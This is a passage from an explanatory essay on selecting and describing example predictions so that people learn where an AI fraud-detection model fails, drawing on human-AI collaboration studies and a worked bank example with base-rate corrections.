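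Like submodular pick, this procedure is greedy, but it selects cases using errors instead of features. It therefore needs labelled cases from outside the model's training data, an estimate of how often people get each case wrong, and a measure of similarity. Mozannar and colleagues tested it on crowd workers who answered questions about text passages. About half of those who were taught this way correctly identified where the model tended to fail, and their performance improved. This is encouraging, but the other half still had a wrong or incomplete picture of the model's failures, even after training designed to teach them.

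Missed fraud would be harder to teach, because it often looks like legitimate spending. In the earlier example, 100 of the bank's 100,000 payments have the new-phone signal, and 12 of those 100 are frauds. If the model ignores the signal and passes all 100, it is right about 88 of them. The algorithm can require that the same decision be right for most cases in a group. Under that requirement, it would teach users to trust the model on payments from new phones.

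To get a more useful lesson, the bank would have to drop this requirement and treat a missed fraud as much more costly than an unnecessary check. An analyst who checked every payment from a new phone would find a missed fraud in about one of every eight, compared with one in 714 if they checked payments at random. The supermarket fraud without a new phone may offer no lesson, because nothing in the data distinguishes it from the cardholder's own shopping.

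A simpler approach is to tell people where the model does badly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested statements such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The 225 crowd workers detected fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. In each task, a third worked alone, a third saw the AI's answers, and a third saw both the AI's answers and statements about the two groups of cases where it did badly.

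On reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, people with descriptions were more accurate than people working alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. The descriptions helped most clearly with two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. People who saw only its answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this.

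The descriptions did not significantly affect how well people judged the reviews that the AI handled badly. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know whether to override the AI. For reviews with more than three exclamation marks, the AI was right only 20% of the time, so reversing its answer would have been right 80% of the time. Evidently, people need to know both which cases a warning covers and how to act on it.

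Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups with and without descriptions, so measuring only trust would have missed the benefit for woodpeckers.

For fraud, such a description should give recall, for example "The model missed all 12 known frauds from new phones", so that an analyst knows what to check. "The model is 88% accurate on payments from new phones" would be true in the example above, but would sound reassuring.

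### Distorted rates and visible errors

One objection to showing more fraud is that it misrepresents real traffic. In a selection of ten frauds and ten legitimate payments, the bank's model is wrong on about seven of the 20 (35%), while its error rate on real traffic is 0.18%. A reader could conclude that fraud is common or that most of the model's decisions are unreliable.

Cabrera and colleagues' experiment had a similar mismatch. They told people that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 22 of the 30 cases each person saw (73%), because ten of those cases came from the groups on which it did badly. It was right on 30% of those ten and 95% of the rest. To match the stated 90%, difficult cases could make up only about 8% of the total, which the researchers say would have made the task too long. The mismatch was the same with and without descriptions, so it should not affect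 the comparison between them. But the experiment cannot show whether people corrected for it.

The bank can print the true shares next to the cases, although this may not be enough. Participants in the dengue experiment had read that the disease was very rare in Europe, but their answers still moved towards dengue with the unbalanced model. Even so, printing the shares lets readers correct for the extra frauds, which would be impossible if the sample contained no frauds at all.

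Visible errors can also make people reject good advice, as many participants in that experiment did. A manager who sees the model miss seven frauds out of ten might scrap it. That could be a mistake, because 60 of the 100 payments it flags are frauds, compared with an average of 0.2 in 100 random payments. The bank should therefore show how its alternatives perform on the same known frauds. If another system catches half of them at a similar cost, rejecting this one would be reasonable.

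Cabrera and colleagues suggest that describing a model's failures makes people rely on it more elsewhere, which would reduce this risk. Their evidence is weak, because they report no significant difference on the other 20 cases between people who saw descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

### Fraud without a label

A bank can stratify only by the frauds that somebody has noticed. Suppose again that cardholders never notice 40 of the 140 missed frauds, so the bank counts them as correct passes. Few, if any, are likely to appear among the legitimate cases in a selection, because the bank has recorded 99,800 correct passes. The larger problem is that they cannot appear among the known frauds, and they may differ from those frauds, for example by involving small amounts that are easy to overlook on a statement. The share of frauds that go unnoticed can be much larger than in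 this example, as it may have been in the Dutch insurer's data.

If the bank used payments that are several weeks old, cardholders would have had time to dispute most of the frauds they notice. To find the other frauds, the bank would have to investigate undisputed payments, for example by calling cardholders. If it called the cardholders for 500 of the 1,000 passed payments nearest the threshold, it would find about 25 of the 50 frauds there, enough for a reasonable estimate of the total.

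The other 98,900 passed payments contain 90 missed frauds. If the bank called about 500 randomly chosen payments from this group, it would have a 63% chance of finding no fraud. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with almost 600 frauds in the group. The bank can therefore learn a lot from calls about doubtful payments, but it would need more than a few hundred calls to learn much about the frauds that the model confidently passes.

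### Twenty cases for the bank

For the bank's model, a selection of 20 predictions could combine several of these methods. Random sampling picks ten of the known frauds and four of the false alarms. Submodular pick selects the other six from the correct passes so that they cover different ordinary reasons. The explanations in the table are invented examples.

| Type of case | Cases shown | Number in 100,000 payments | Share of all payments | Example of an explanation |
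|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught fraud | 3 | 60 | 0.06% | Purchase abroad, unusually large amount |
| Missed fraud | 7 | 140 | 0.14% | Familiar shop, usual amount |
| False alarm | 4 | 40 | 0.04% | Purchase abroad, first visit to this shop |
| Correct pass | 6 | 99,760 | 99.76% | Familiar shop, home country |

The bank could print this note above the cases: "Half of these payments are fraudulent, compared with 0.2% of all payments. The model caught 60 of 200 known frauds, and 60 of its 100 fraud flags were correct." It could add that each fraud shown represents 20 payments, while each legitimate payment the model correctly passed represents more than 16,000.

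Three catches and seven misses is the average result. The draw would include between one and five caught frauds more than nine times in ten, so the printed recall, which uses all 200 frauds, is the better estimate. Even so, a model with 90% recall would catch five or fewer of the ten less than 0.2% of the time, so the ten frauds alone would usually be enough to distinguish the two models.

The cases should appear in random order, because Nourani and colleagues found that first impressions affected how students used the tool. For each payment, the reader would first decide for herself whether it was fraud, then see the model's label and explanation, and finally learn the true outcome. With the missed fraud at the supermarket, she will probably agree with the label and explanation before she learns that both were wrong.

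If cardholders never noticed 40 of the missed frauds, the reader would see about four catches and six misses, and the printed recall of 37.5% would be too high. The line above the cases should therefore keep the word "known" and give the date of the last disputes the bank counted.
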